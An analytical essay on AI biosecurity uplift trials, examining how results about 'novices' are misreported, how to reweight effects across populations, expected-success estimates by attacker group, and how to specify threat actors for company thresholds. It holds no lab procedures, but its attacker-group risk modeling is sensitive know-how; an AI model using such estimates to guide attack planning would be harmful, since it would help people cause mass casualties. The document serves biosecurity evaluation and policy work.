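A success rate near zero also makes an effect harder to detect. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success at the usual 5% significance level. If the baseline success rate were 20%, they would need about 170 people with AI and 170 without. If it were 2%, they would need about 1,200 in each group. The Boston trial had 153 participants in total, and success rates on its core tasks were close to zero. Success rates on the Los Alamos procedure were closer to 100%.

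### When AI helps some groups more than others

How much AI helps may depend on a person's training. It should help people with little knowledge most if it mainly supplies what they lack. But if people need knowledge to ask good questions and notice mistakes, those who already have some should benefit most. The next table applies both patterns to the same three groups, again with invented figures. In the first pattern, AI multiplies the odds by 4 for the weakest group, 2 for the middle group and 1.2 for the strongest. In the second, the order is reversed.

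| Success without AI | With AI, if it replaces knowledge | With AI, if it rewards knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 60% | 64.3% | 85.7% |

A trial of the middle group would produce the same success rate under either pattern, so a developer could not use it to decide whether to worry more about laypeople or specialists. Existing trials do not settle the question, because Hong and colleagues' test of prior experience was too imprecise, and although OpenAI's experts gained more than its students, the two groups used different versions of the model.

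### Carrying an average to another population

If researchers know the effect in each group, they can estimate the average effect in a population with a different mix of people. They multiply each group's gain by that group's share of the new population and add up the results:

average gain = (share of group 1 × gain in group 1) + (share of group 2 × gain in group 2) + …

This is called reweighting. The gains here are absolute differences, which can be averaged in this way, unlike odds ratios.

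In a hypothetical trial of 80 biology undergraduates and 20 laypeople, AI raises the undergraduates' success rate by 15 percentage points and the laypeople's by 2. The average gain is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 2 = 12.4 points. If a developer is concerned about a population that is 10% biology undergraduates and 90% laypeople, the same model and data give an average gain of 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.3 points, about a quarter as large.

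The calculation works only if every group in the new population also took part in the trial. Suppose the population is 10% biology undergraduates, 60% laypeople and 30% software engineers. The first two groups contribute 2.7 points to the average gain, but the trial included no engineers, so their contribution is unknown. If engineers could gain anywhere from 0 to 20 points, the average could be anywhere from 2.7 to 8.7. Recruiting more biology undergraduates would not narrow that range.

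Having only a few members of a group in the trial is only slightly better than having none. If 10 of the 20 laypeople had AI, a single extra success among them would raise the laypeople's measured gain by 10 points. That would raise the average gain by 2 points in the original trial, but by 9 points if the results were reweighted to a population that is 90% laypeople. The participants in each group must also resemble the people they represent. Students who volunteer for a laboratory trial may learn faster than other students, and reweighting by degree would not correct for that.

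No participant in the Boston trial reported a doctorate, so nobody can reweight its results to cover scientists who have one. Chan and colleagues recommend that evaluations report uplift separately for each relevant group of users instead of extrapolating from one population. Other researchers could then reweight the results themselves.

### Counting expected successes

An average gain still leaves out how many people would try. A simple way to include this is to calculate the expected number of successes, which is a sum over groups:

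expected successes = sum of (number of people × share who attempt × chance of success)

In the invented example below, one person in a million attempts the task each year, whatever their training. There are 100 million laypeople, 10 million people with partial training and 1 million specialists, so the groups make 100, 10 and 1 attempts a year. The first AI model fills gaps for people who know some of the subject, and the second can guide almost anyone.

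| Group | Attempts | Without AI | With the gap-filling model | With the model that guides anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 100 | 0.1% → 0.1 successes | 0.2% → 0.2 | 2% → **2.0** |
| Partial training | 10 | 2% → 0.2 successes | 10% → **1.0** | 15% → 1.5 |
| Specialists | 1 | 40% → **0.4** successes | 50% → 0.5 | 60% → 0.6 |

The most important group changes from specialists to people with partial training and then to laypeople, although specialists always have by far the best chance of success. With the second model, laypeople account for most of the additional successes, even though they gain only 1.9 percentage points and specialists gain 20.

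A trial could easily miss that 1.9-point gain, and uplift may be hardest to detect in the group that contributes most to the total. The Boston trial gave AI to 77 people. If the same number of laypeople used the second model, there would be about a one in five chance that none of them succeeded.

### An estimate with real groups

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses the same kind of calculation to estimate the risk from individuals and groups of up to five people who try to cause an epidemic. Righetti divides people who could afford the equipment into three groups: those with a doctorate in laboratory biology, those with a bachelor's degree in a STEM subject, and everyone else. He imagines a future trial in which AI enables an extra 10% of STEM graduates to make a known virus in a laboratory.

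| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success, baseline | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Laboratory success, AI scenario | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Attempts per million people a year, baseline | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Attempts per million people a year, AI scenario | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Expected successes per 1,000 years, baseline | 6 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
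| Expected successes per 1,000 years, AI scenario | 12 | 34 | 10 |

The last two rows come from multiplying Righetti's central estimates, including his allowance for practical obstacles outside the laboratory. His own baseline figures differ from these, probably because he ran simulations over wide ranges of inputs. He gives yearly chances of an attack of 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05%, or 3.5, 1 and 0.5 per 1,000 years. Biology PhDs come first at baseline either way, but STEM graduates overtake them by a wide margin in the AI scenario. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1% before any safeguards, with a 90% range of 0.15% to about 13%.

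The imagined trial would test only STEM graduates, so Righetti had to assume how much AI would help the other two groups. He doubled the success rate of biology PhDs, which multiplies their odds of success by much less than he assumed for STEM graduates. If AI multiplied both groups' odds equally, the PhDs' success rate would be about 75%, and they would be expected to succeed about 23 times per 1,000 years. STEM graduates would still have more expected successes, so the ranking does not depend heavily on that assumption.

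The implied risk depends heavily on how likely each group is to make an attempt. Righetti's central estimate is that biology PhDs are ten times as likely as STEM graduates to try, partly because they know more about the possibility and have a better chance of succeeding. But his range for PhDs is 0.03 to 3 attempts per million people a year. At the bottom of that range, their baseline total would fall from 6 to 0.6, and STEM graduates would already be the most important group. No uplift trial can measure the likelihood of an attempt, and Righetti considers it harder to estimate than the other inputs.

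### Who thinks which group matters most

Those who worry most about novices point to how many of them there are. In an online discussion of the Boston trial, one commenter supposed that one person in a million would want to kill millions of people. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 with biology doctorates. With 1,500 times as many people willing to try, novices would pose the greater risk at any success rate above 0.04%, even if specialists succeeded 60% of the time.

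The forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* takes a similar view. It attributes the historical rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits and expects many people and groups to be motivated to use the technology if AI makes it widely available. That argument gives priority to keeping such weapons away from attackers with few resources.

The argument from numbers is weaker if an attack requires many steps. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) compare many attackers who have few resources with a few powerful ones. They assume that power follows a power-law distribution, so very few attackers have a lot of it, and that more powerful attackers have a better chance at each step. In their model, an attack with many steps is likely to come from a highly powerful attacker, even though weaker attackers are far more numerous. As the number of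 steps falls, weaker attackers can quickly become the more likely source.

Suppose that 1,000 novices and one specialist each attempt a task that requires success at every step. At each step, a novice has a 30% chance of success and the specialist has a 90% chance.

| Number of steps | Expected successes, 1,000 novices | Expected successes, one specialist |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
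| 6 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 0.59 |

The specialist's advantage multiplies with every step, so removing a few steps is enough to reverse the order. An AI model that reliably did some of the steps for its user could have this effect. But Sandberg and Nelson also find that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on attackers, so a model that helped only with the easy steps would change little.

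Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step is vastly harder than the rest, so only well-resourced attackers who intend harm could develop a weapon with very severe consequences. He presents this as a reply to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says attribute most of the danger to low-resourced actors. In their abstract, they say nearly the opposite, except when there are few steps, so the two papers disagree less than Montague suggests. His argument is also about new agents that can spread widely, so it applies more to the companies' thresholds for new weapons than to their thresholds for novices, which concern known weapons.

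Others are more concerned about people with partial training, who may already be able to do most of the work but lack specific knowledge that a model could supply. One participant in the online discussion expected the main uplift in 2027 and 2028 to go to people with a bachelor's degree in biology or chemistry who are good at using AI. Righetti also puts the most weight on graduates in his AI scenario, although his STEM group includes many people who have never studied biology.

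The calculation about numbers drew a reply from the forum author who argued for measuring experts first. She accepted that far more potential attackers are novices, but repeated that AI would help people with more expertise first. She also thought that an expert's attempt would do more damage on average. The formula for expected successes does not include damage, so a group that succeeds less often could still account for more expected deaths.

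Her point about timing can be right even if novices eventually contribute most of the risk. In the example with two AI models, people with partial training gain most from the first model, and laypeople become the most important group only with the second. A developer that tested only laypeople would find that the first model made almost no difference, even though it more than doubled total expected successes.

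Experts are harder to compare with one another than novices are, because one may have three years of experience and another twenty. The forum author proposes comparing each expert's results on similar tasks with and without AI, with half the experts using AI first. A commenter replied that ordinary random assignment would probably be enough with about 100 experts. Both designs could measure how much AI helps experts, but not how many experts would misuse it.

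### Whether volunteers resemble attackers

Even when a trial recruits people with the right training, they might behave differently from attackers. Participants in the Boston trial worked alone for pay and didn't need to hide what they were doing.

Attackers may be more motivated than trial participants. If motivation raised their success rate without AI from 2% to 20%, and AI doubled the odds of success in either case, AI would add 13.3 percentage points instead of 1.9, and the trial would understate the danger. But determined people might also learn more from books, courses and other people, leaving less for AI to add.

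Most attackers may not be very persistent. Drawing on past plots, a survey and other evidence, Righetti estimates that about 32% of attackers who put in a month of effort would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. By contrast, most participants in Boston attended nearly every session for eight weeks. Paid volunteers with a timetable could be more persistent than many attackers, but less persistent than the most determined few.

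Righetti calculates that about 63% of successes by STEM graduates would come from the few who put in at least a year. This calculation combines estimates of how many people would keep going with survey answers, in which the median respondent put a STEM graduate's chance of making a virus at 0.8% after three months and 7% after a year. To raise the group's overall success rate substantially, AI would probably have to help people succeed within three to six months, before most of them gave up. An eight-week trial measures an even earlier stage, when the success rate without AI is likely to be near zero.

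Working in a team changes the baseline too. If three people try independently and each has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 49%. If AI raises each person's chance to 33.3%, the team's chance rises to 70%. That is a gain of about 22 percentage points, compared with 13.3 for someone working alone. But if each person already has a 60% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is already 94%, so AI can add very little. This calculation doesn't account for the skills that real teammates would share.

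Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the sarin attacks of the 1990s, had little in common with a solitary volunteer. Some members had graduate degrees, and its lead biologist, Seiichi Endo, had studied genetics and medicine at Kyoto University's graduate school. Righetti cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million, adjusted for inflation, on weapons of mass destruction. He excludes the cult from his model of lone attackers because more than five members worked on its weapons.

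The cult's biological programme nevertheless failed, as NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* recounts. Much of what is known about the programme comes from a history by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, which drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders (CNAS, 2011). *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (CNAS, 2011) quotes Richard Danzig, who led that project, on the need for a "hands-on feel" for laboratory work with bacteria. Endo would not count as a novice by education, but a degree did not guarantee the practical skill the programme needed. The case therefore supports concern about trained people with specific gaps if AI can fill those gaps, but it is less worrying if people can learn the missing skill only by practising.

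Other attackers have had different backgrounds. Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letter attacks in the United States, was an anthrax specialist at a government laboratory. Righetti also cites a database with 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents between 1993 and 2024, about half of whom appear to have had a STEM degree. Thirteen cases are too few to show what a typical attacker is like. Most also date from when AI could offer little help, so people without training had more reason to choose another kind of weapon or not to try. If AI removes some of the need for training, future attackers may be less trained than past ones.

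## How a result about one group becomes a claim about another

To estimate the risk from a group of attackers, people need to know which group a study's result describes. Readers of a title, summary or news report often see the word "novice" without the study's eligibility criteria. They then have to guess who the novices were, and may imagine a different group from the one the researchers recruited.

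### From a two-week rule to "153 undergrads"

The rule in the Boston laboratory trial limited participants' hands-on practice to two weeks and set no limit on their education. Hong and colleagues mention neither the rule nor anyone's education in their abstract. They begin with the concern that AI may help "novice actors" acquire dangerous skills, and two sentences later describe a trial of "novice performance". They therefore use "novice" for both possible attackers and the trial's participants, who were mostly students.

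Righetti's post for METR (2026) refers to "153 novices", also without stating the rule, though he advises readers to look at the study first. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* adds that most of them were bachelor's students in STEM subjects. The commentary *From Protocol to Pipette* (March 2026) described the whole sample as "153 undergrads with minimal prior lab experience". According to the paper, 81% were undergraduates, and 22 people already had a bachelor's or master's degree.

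The numerical error is small, and the commentary kept the important point about laboratory experience. But Anthropic's threshold gives "undergraduate STEM degrees" as its example of a basic technical background, and few of the participants had one. Describing the study as a trial of 153 undergraduates makes it sound like a direct test of that threshold, even though undergraduates don't have the degree yet.

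*From Protocol to Pipette* also compares the trial with the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, and concludes that AI is removing mental barriers to dangerous biology faster than physical ones. This may be right, but the two studies tested different kinds of novices. The striking results on written questions came from ten people, about half of them from the humanities, whereas 82% of the Boston participants came from STEM fields. The difference in results could reflect the people as well as the tasks. A fairer comparison would give the same people both kinds of task.

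Other readers have described a low success rate as an inability. The forum author who argues for first measuring experts wrote that untrained undergraduates still can't do the last of the core tasks, but according to Active Site, 18% of the AI group and 12% of the control group did it. A literature review posted on an online forum in mid-2026 states that neither group could complete all the core tasks, but nine people did.

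### Biology students as the experienced group

The same forum review sorts uplift studies by whether their participants were novices, had some experience or were experts. It lists the Boston trial under novices and finds no laboratory study of people with some experience. It recommends repeating the trial with newer models and with experienced participants, such as biology undergraduates.

Half of the Boston participants came from biological fields, and most were students, so the original trial probably included many biology undergraduates. The recommendation makes sense if it means students with months of laboratory practice, whom the two-week rule excluded. But the term "biology undergraduate" doesn't specify how much laboratory experience a student has, and the rule was based on that experience.

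The review also attributes weak laboratory results partly to novices being unintelligent. That may be a joke, but the Boston participants who took a reasoning test scored well above the general average.

A more serious problem is the review's claim that, in the RAND study by Mouton and colleagues, novices with AI could write only plans with major flaws that made them extremely unlikely to succeed. That wording comes from the study's definition of a score of 2 out of 9. It fits one of the two "crimson" cells, the teams with little experience of biology or language models, and the other scored even lower. But the "black" cell, which also lacked biology experience, got the highest score of all.

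The review adds that these novices had trouble with models refusing to answer, but the complaints that Mouton and colleagues quote came from the red cells, each of which was supposed to include someone with biology experience. The review's table also records that AI made no difference to novices compared with a control group. That finding can only have come from the red cells, because no crimson or black cell worked without AI. The review lists the same study under people with some experience as well, so it uses one result for mixed teams as evidence about two separate groups.

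### Non-experts who beat experts

In its summary of the study by Zhang and colleagues, Scale AI says "non-experts" with AI did better than trained experts on several tests. The summary describes both groups of participants, one with STEM backgrounds and one from the humanities, so a reader could reasonably assume that both groups beat the experts.

The comparison with experts appears to rest only on the smaller group, the ten people classed as "non-STEM". They took the written tests on which Zhang and colleagues collected expert scores. The 47 people with programming experience, the group closest to Anthropic's threshold, did coding tasks and a long virology task, for which the paper reports no expert scores.

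In a one-sentence summary on a Scale website, Zhang and colleagues say that AI enables novices to outperform "even experts on biosecurity-relevant tasks". The summary leaves out that experts did better on one test and had much less time for each question.

The study's finding on safeguards changed in a similar way. In the study, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty. In the abstract, these participants "reported little difficulty", and *From Protocol to Pipette* states that nearly 90% reported no difficulty at all. Both versions treat people who didn't mention a problem as if they had said they had little or none.

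### OpenAI's novice in the news

In this case the group changed within two days. On June 18, 2025, OpenAI announced in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach its High threshold. The main text warned that people with "minimal expertise" might misuse such models, and only a footnote mentioned basic training. Axios spoke to OpenAI executives and covered the announcement the same day in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). Fortune followed on June 19 with Nolan's *OpenAI warns its future models will have a higher risk of aiding* (2025) and returned to the subject in July (Fortune, 2025).

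| Where the wording appears | Who might get help from a model |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" |
| OpenAI's announcement, footnote | "novice actors with basic relevant training" |
| OpenAI's announcement, main text | "people with minimal expertise" |
| Axios | "those without a background in biology" |
| Nolan, main text | people with "little to no scientific expertise" |
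| Nolan, summary at the top | "individuals with no scientific background" |
| Fortune, July | "individuals with little scientific background" |

Each phrase is similar to the ones before and after it, but the framework and Nolan's summary describe different people. The hypothetical film graduate fits Nolan's summary but doesn't meet OpenAI's threshold. The biology student clearly meets the threshold, but the wording in Axios excludes her because she has a background in biology.

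The journalists may share responsibility with OpenAI. The company itself used the phrase "minimal expertise", which could easily describe someone with no training. Axios and Fortune also attribute the term "novice uplift" to the company, although it does not appear in the announcement. The term may have come from the executives, who could have explained it more loosely than the framework does.

### One study that reassures and one that alarms

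In its abstract for the study by Mouton and colleagues, RAND says that existing language models "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". The abstract does not describe the participants. The main comparison was between plans from 12 teams of researchers, so RAND generalizes from the quality of plans to the risk of an attack, and from these teams to attackers in general. In the report, Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that their participants might have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers.

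The word "measurably" also matters because there were so few teams. Based on the published scores, the 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better on the nine-point scale. Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that readers should not treat the findings of this and another recent experiment as conclusive, and saw the two studies mainly as a chance to improve later research.

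Zhang and colleagues go too far in the other direction. They write that AI may be lowering a historical barrier to biological weapons, "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge". They conclude that governments and developers must either show that models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or introduce much stronger safeguards. Stronger safeguards might be sensible anyway, but the study could not measure the practical part of tacit knowledge because participants never entered a laboratory. The researchers call the effect on laboratory work an urgent open question.

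The Boston trial has also changed people's views of risks it did not test. In his post for METR, Righetti reports that several people lowered their estimates of current risk after seeing the result. He says the trial directly addressed only one way that AI could cause harm, but he thinks it offers useful insights into many others, partly because models' scores in different fields tend to rise together. That correlation is a reason to expect a model that is weak in one field to be weak in another, but it doesn't show that people with different training get equal help from the same model.

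### Why the group changes

Whether someone is a novice depends on the task. A chemist with a doctorate can be a novice at growing cells, and a biology student can be a novice at programming. When a summary leaves out the task, readers are likely to imagine someone who is inexperienced at everything.

Calling people novices also makes them seem more alike than they are. The forum author who favours measuring experts argued that novices are, by definition, roughly interchangeable. But the two-week rule made the Boston participants similar only in laboratory practice. Their education ranged from a high school diploma to a master's degree. Their reasoning ability also varied, and control-group participants with higher reasoning scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture.

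Abstracts make the problem worse because they are short and many people read nothing else. Hong and colleagues describe the participants' education in their results and give the entry rule only in the methods section, after the discussion. Zhang and colleagues define "novice" in their introduction but give the details of participants' backgrounds only in an appendix. Both papers disclose this information, but a policy adviser who reads only the abstracts could not tell the two groups apart.

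There is also little evidence about the people the thresholds describe. No large public laboratory trial has recruited mainly STEM graduates, the group in Anthropic's threshold, so anyone writing about that threshold has to cite a study of a different group. Hong and colleagues note that earlier laboratory studies were rare and had at most ten participants. Companies may have more evidence than they publish. According to the forum review, Meta has said it ran an uplift trial with novices but has not released the results.

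General claims are useful to both sides of the debate. Someone who wants stricter rules will find "novices beat experts" more useful than a result about ten people, most of them from outside science. Likewise, "AI did not help novices" makes a stronger case for releasing a model than a trial too small to detect a moderate effect. Righetti observes in the METR post that policymakers want yes-or-no answers, while scientific results come with caveats. The rule for who could enter a study is one of the easiest caveats to drop, because the claim still reads well without it.

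### When a result does carry over

Some generalisations between groups are reasonable. If people with little training can complete a task with AI, people with more training probably can too, given the same model and the same amount of time. Under the same conditions, if people with more training fail at a task, people with less training will probably fail as well.

| Result in the group tested | What it suggests about a better trained group | What it suggests about a less trained group |
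|---|---|---|
| Most people succeed with AI | They would probably succeed too | Very little |
| Almost nobody succeeds with AI | Very little | They would probably fail too |

If novices succeed with AI, we can infer that a better trained group would too, but we cannot infer that AI would give that group the same uplift. The better trained group might have succeeded without AI, in which case the model added nothing. An odds ratio such as the 4.16 reported by Zhang and colleagues therefore cannot be assumed to apply to people with more biology training, even if their scores with AI would be at least as high.

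A "better trained" group also has to be at least as good at everything that matters for the task. Some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues had experience testing language models, so a biology graduate who rarely uses a chatbot might do worse than they did. In the RAND study, a team without biology experience produced the best plan. People's degrees are therefore only a rough guide to how they will perform.

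With those limits, the results from the ten people are relevant to the thresholds, even though most of the ten fall outside both companies' definitions. If they can score 27.7% on a difficult virology test with AI, people with a basic technical background and similar skill with AI can probably do at least as well. Applying the result to this second group may therefore be sound for the test, but not for laboratory work.

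The low completion rate in the Boston study applies mainly to people with less preparation than its participants. Only about 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, so film graduates would probably not have done much better under the same conditions. The rate is much weaker evidence about biology graduates who have spent months in a laboratory. The study's other finding, that there was no clear difference between participants with and without AI, does not necessarily apply to film graduates or to these biology graduates.

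How much evidence a claim needs also depends on whether it is about some novices or all of them. One convincing trial in which AI helped biology students would be enough to show that AI can help some novices. If AI did not help the students, it might still help other novices, such as engineers or laypeople, so the claim that "AI does not help novices" needs evidence from many more groups if it means all novices.

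People can also make a less certain generalisation openly, by putting a number on the step from one group to a wider risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what a future repeat of the Boston trial would imply. They predicted that if it found a fivefold uplift among novices in the laboratory, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely, so they did not assume that the risk would rise in proportion to the uplift. Forecasters had overestimated participants' success in the original trial, and their outbreak estimate could easily be wrong too, but critics can at least see the number and dispute it.

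## How the novice could be specified so that claims can be tested

The claim that AI helps novices make biological weapons is hard to disprove because people have not agreed on who the novices are. Suppose that students in a trial do much better with AI. Someone who believes the claim can count the students as novices and cite the result. If the students do no better, the same person can say that they were the wrong novices, because real attackers would have a degree, more time or more skill with chatbots. If people accept both responses, no trial can count against the claim.

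Conversely, sceptics can cite every null result and dismiss every positive one because the participants were too educated. They can also read too much into a null result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a planning trial in which ten people used a model called Beam and ten used another, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Beam's developers concluded that neither model offers "material bio uplift to novice threat actors". But with only one of ten Beam users scoring above zero, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Comparing two models also can't show how much either helps beyond the internet alone.

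### One threshold and one null result

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons, which gives an undergraduate STEM degree as an example, and the Boston laboratory trial provide a fair test of the charge. If 40% of the AI group had completed the core tasks, compared with 7% of the control group, many readers would have concluded that the models had reached the threshold, since 82% of the participants came from STEM fields. In the actual trial, the AI group did no better than the control group. A defender of the claim can point out that few participants had such a degree, that the entry rule excluded experienced biology graduates, and that eight weeks is a short time. These points are true, but they would also have been true if the AI group had succeeded, and few people would have raised them then.

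Part of this asymmetry is justified, because a success among students is better evidence about more highly trained people than a failure is. The Boston trial could therefore have provided good evidence that the models had reached Anthropic's threshold, but a failure could not have shown that they were below it.

People have also been less stubborn than the charge implies. Several lowered their estimates of the risk after the Boston result, according to Righetti's post for METR. Anthropic says it cannot rule out uplift, which is weaker than claiming that uplift exists.

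A claim that doesn't specify the size of the effect is also hard to refute with a null result. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. They calculate that their trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, but only about half that chance of detecting a doubling. Anyone who thinks a doubling would be dangerous can reasonably say that the trial might have missed it.

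The trial is more informative about absolute differences. Based on the published counts, the 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on completing the core tasks runs from about 10 percentage points worse to 7 points better. Righetti gives 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that future trials might find. If a developer had said beforehand that 15 points was the smallest gain it would consider material, the result would have been evidence against material uplift, at least for people like these participants over eight weeks.

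### The critics' case and the replies

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that anyone who says AI increases biological risk needs a sound account of how it does so and a robust way to test that account. They found that existing research was often speculative or weak in its methods. They also want researchers to study the whole chain from idea to release, because finding information is only an early part of it.

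A trial's result can circulate without a description of who was tested. The review by Peppin and colleagues lists a trial of Anthropic's Claude 3 as finding "minor uplift", with no stated sample size or level of expertise. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers at Amazon and the consulting firm Nemesys Insights, lists what appears to be the same trial as having 30 experts and no significant uplift. A reader who saw only the first description might take it as evidence about novices.

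The review concluded that harm from AI in biology was a future risk and not an immediate threat, and warned that dismissing it would be irresponsible. Its evidence predates the models of 2025 and the Boston trial, so its conclusion is weak evidence about current models. The request for precise accounts of the threat is still reasonable.

One reply is that thresholds exist to prompt caution. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body that helped fund the Boston trial, recommends using the novice threshold mainly to decide when to assess a model further or add safeguards. This is a good defence of the safeguards, but it does not support a company's or campaigner's claim that AI helps novices. Even for safeguards, it should be possible for a result to show that they are unnecessary. Anthropic assumed this was possible when it said in 2025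 that it might remove the extra protections on Claude Opus 4.

If real attackers vary too much for a single definition, researchers can test several groups and name each one. Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that a representative sample is possible, but researchers should still decide which group matters before they see the results.

A precise public definition of a novice could also help developers game the test. Amazon's trial covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios and found material uplift only in the radiological one. The company then trained the model on data aimed at the weaknesses the trial revealed, updated its content filters and retested the model against the same criteria, and it passed. Safety testing should work this way, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the model became safer in general or only on that test. A less scrupulous developer could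 recruit whichever eligible people were least likely to benefit from AI. Having an outside body choose the participants and the task would make both problems less likely.

Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that reports on these tests may draw attention to ways of misusing AI, and UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, says its work is too sensitive for it to publish all its methods. Most of the danger comes from publishing the tasks and scoring guides. An attacker would learn very little from the participants' degrees or from how large a gain counts as material, so a developer could publish those details and show the task to outside reviewers in confidence.

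### Proposals for describing the actor

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift is a clear concept only within an explicit threat model, which describes an attacker's motives and resources. For a lone attacker with little money, uplift might mean completing a procedure with poor materials and no new equipment. For another attacker, the amount produced might matter more than whether the procedure worked at all. The threat model would also determine whether study participants should work alone or in a group.

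But they want such trials to describe how AI changes what people do, not to test a hypothesis. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that the AI group include about one person for every attempt a determined attacker would make before giving up. If an attacker has a 1% chance of stopping after each failure, the group should have at least 100 people. With 100 people and a 1% success rate, researchers would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one success. However, a developer still needs a yes-or-no answer when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

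The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes people with no scientific background, a general STEM background and advanced biology degrees. It reports full consensus only on the importance of measuring uplift for low-skilled actors, and its members describe even those actors differently. As of May 2025, Google DeepMind's threshold referred to a "low-resourced actor", which describes money or equipment more than training, while Meta's referred to small cells of people with low or moderate skill. Microsoft separated two groups that other companies leave together. It rated a model High if it gave someone with a STEM education meaningful help with a known weapon, and Critical if it made the task significantly easier for a low-skilled person. The hypothetical software engineer and film graduate would therefore fall under different thresholds.

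The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, distinguishes actors partly by the kind of AI they could use. Peppin and colleagues cite its 2024 report, among other sources, when they argue that specialised biological design tools pose a risk mainly when used by states and sophisticated users. A specification for novices would therefore need to cover the type of AI as well as the person.

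Official guidance is less specific about training. Amazon's researchers quote the terms "non-experts" and "lone actor" from 2025 guidance by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but neither term specifies a level of education. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports a trial of 157 people that UK AISI commissioned to study attackers with less than expert skill, but the trial concerned cybersecurity.

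Amazon's trial comes closest to a usable definition. Biology participants had to have completed at least one college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related subject, but could not have finished a biology degree. The researchers also decided in advance that a gain would count as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, both for plans that people wrote from scratch with AI and for existing plans that they revised with it.

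The two limits on who could take part in Amazon's trial are more defensible than the reasons given for them. The trial excluded people with no technical education on the grounds that they could not act on a model's advice, but a trial could test this. It excluded trained biologists partly on the grounds that their expertise would inflate the measured effect. With random assignment, the control group would have the same expertise, so including biologists would be more likely to hide an effect, because they could succeed without AI. The upper limit also excludes biology graduates, who fit Anthropic's threshold, so a null result from Amazon's trial could not show that a model was below that threshold.

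*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* provides a template for stating a result. For the Boston trial, the statement would be roughly that, among Boston-area adults with at most two weeks of laboratory practice, access to mid-2025 models for eight weeks changed completion of the core tasks by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (interval −10 to 7) compared with the internet alone. Any claim about other people needs further evidence. The proposal also calls for researchers to fix subgroups in advance, including by skill with AI, and to meet a much stricter standard of significance (p below 0.005) before announcing a new effect. That standard would reduce false alarms but make real uplift easier to miss, so developers need a separate rule for concluding that a model is safe. No standards body has adopted the proposal, which states that it still needs expert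 review and pilot testing.

### A worked specification

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model reaches Anthropic's threshold for known weapons. It decides before recruiting anyone that the threshold covers a model that can help some STEM graduates, even if it cannot help all of them. It then recruits two groups, using the following illustrative limits:

| Feature | Graduates in other STEM subjects | Biology graduates |
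|---|---|---|
| Education | Bachelor's degree in engineering, computing, physics or mathematics, and no higher degree | Bachelor's degree in a biological field, and no higher degree |
| Score on a first-year university biology test | Below 50% | 60% or more |
| Laboratory practice in biology | At most 20 hours | 50 to 300 hours |
| Skill with AI | Pass a practical test on an unrelated subject, after training if necessary | Same |
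| Team size | One person | One person |
| Time | 320 hours over 16 weeks | Same |
| Budget | $5,000 for materials, with equipment provided | Same |

The knowledge test excludes an engineer who has taught herself biology, whom a rule based on degrees would admit. The limit on practice admits biology graduates who would have been too experienced for the Boston trial. Because every participant has to pass the AI test, a null result cannot be blamed on participants not knowing how to use a chatbot.

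Each group has 200 people, and the developer randomly gives half of them the model without its safeguards. The other half have the internet with AI tools blocked. Outside experts choose a harmless laboratory task that represents the relevant skills, and staff judge success without knowing who had AI. A few experienced biologists first complete the task within the time limit, so that a null result can't be explained by the task being impossible.

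The developer publishes its decision rule along with the entry criteria:

- The result counts **for** material uplift if AI raises the success rate by at least 15 percentage points and the whole 95% confidence interval is above zero.
- It counts **against** material uplift if the whole interval is below 15 points.
- Any other result is **inconclusive**.

The table shows how this would work in one group, with 100 people on each side:

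| Succeed without AI | Succeed with AI | Difference and 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 22 points (11 to 33) | For |
| 10 | 11 | 1 point (−8 to 10) | Against |
| 10 | 19 | 9 points (−1 to 19) | Inconclusive |

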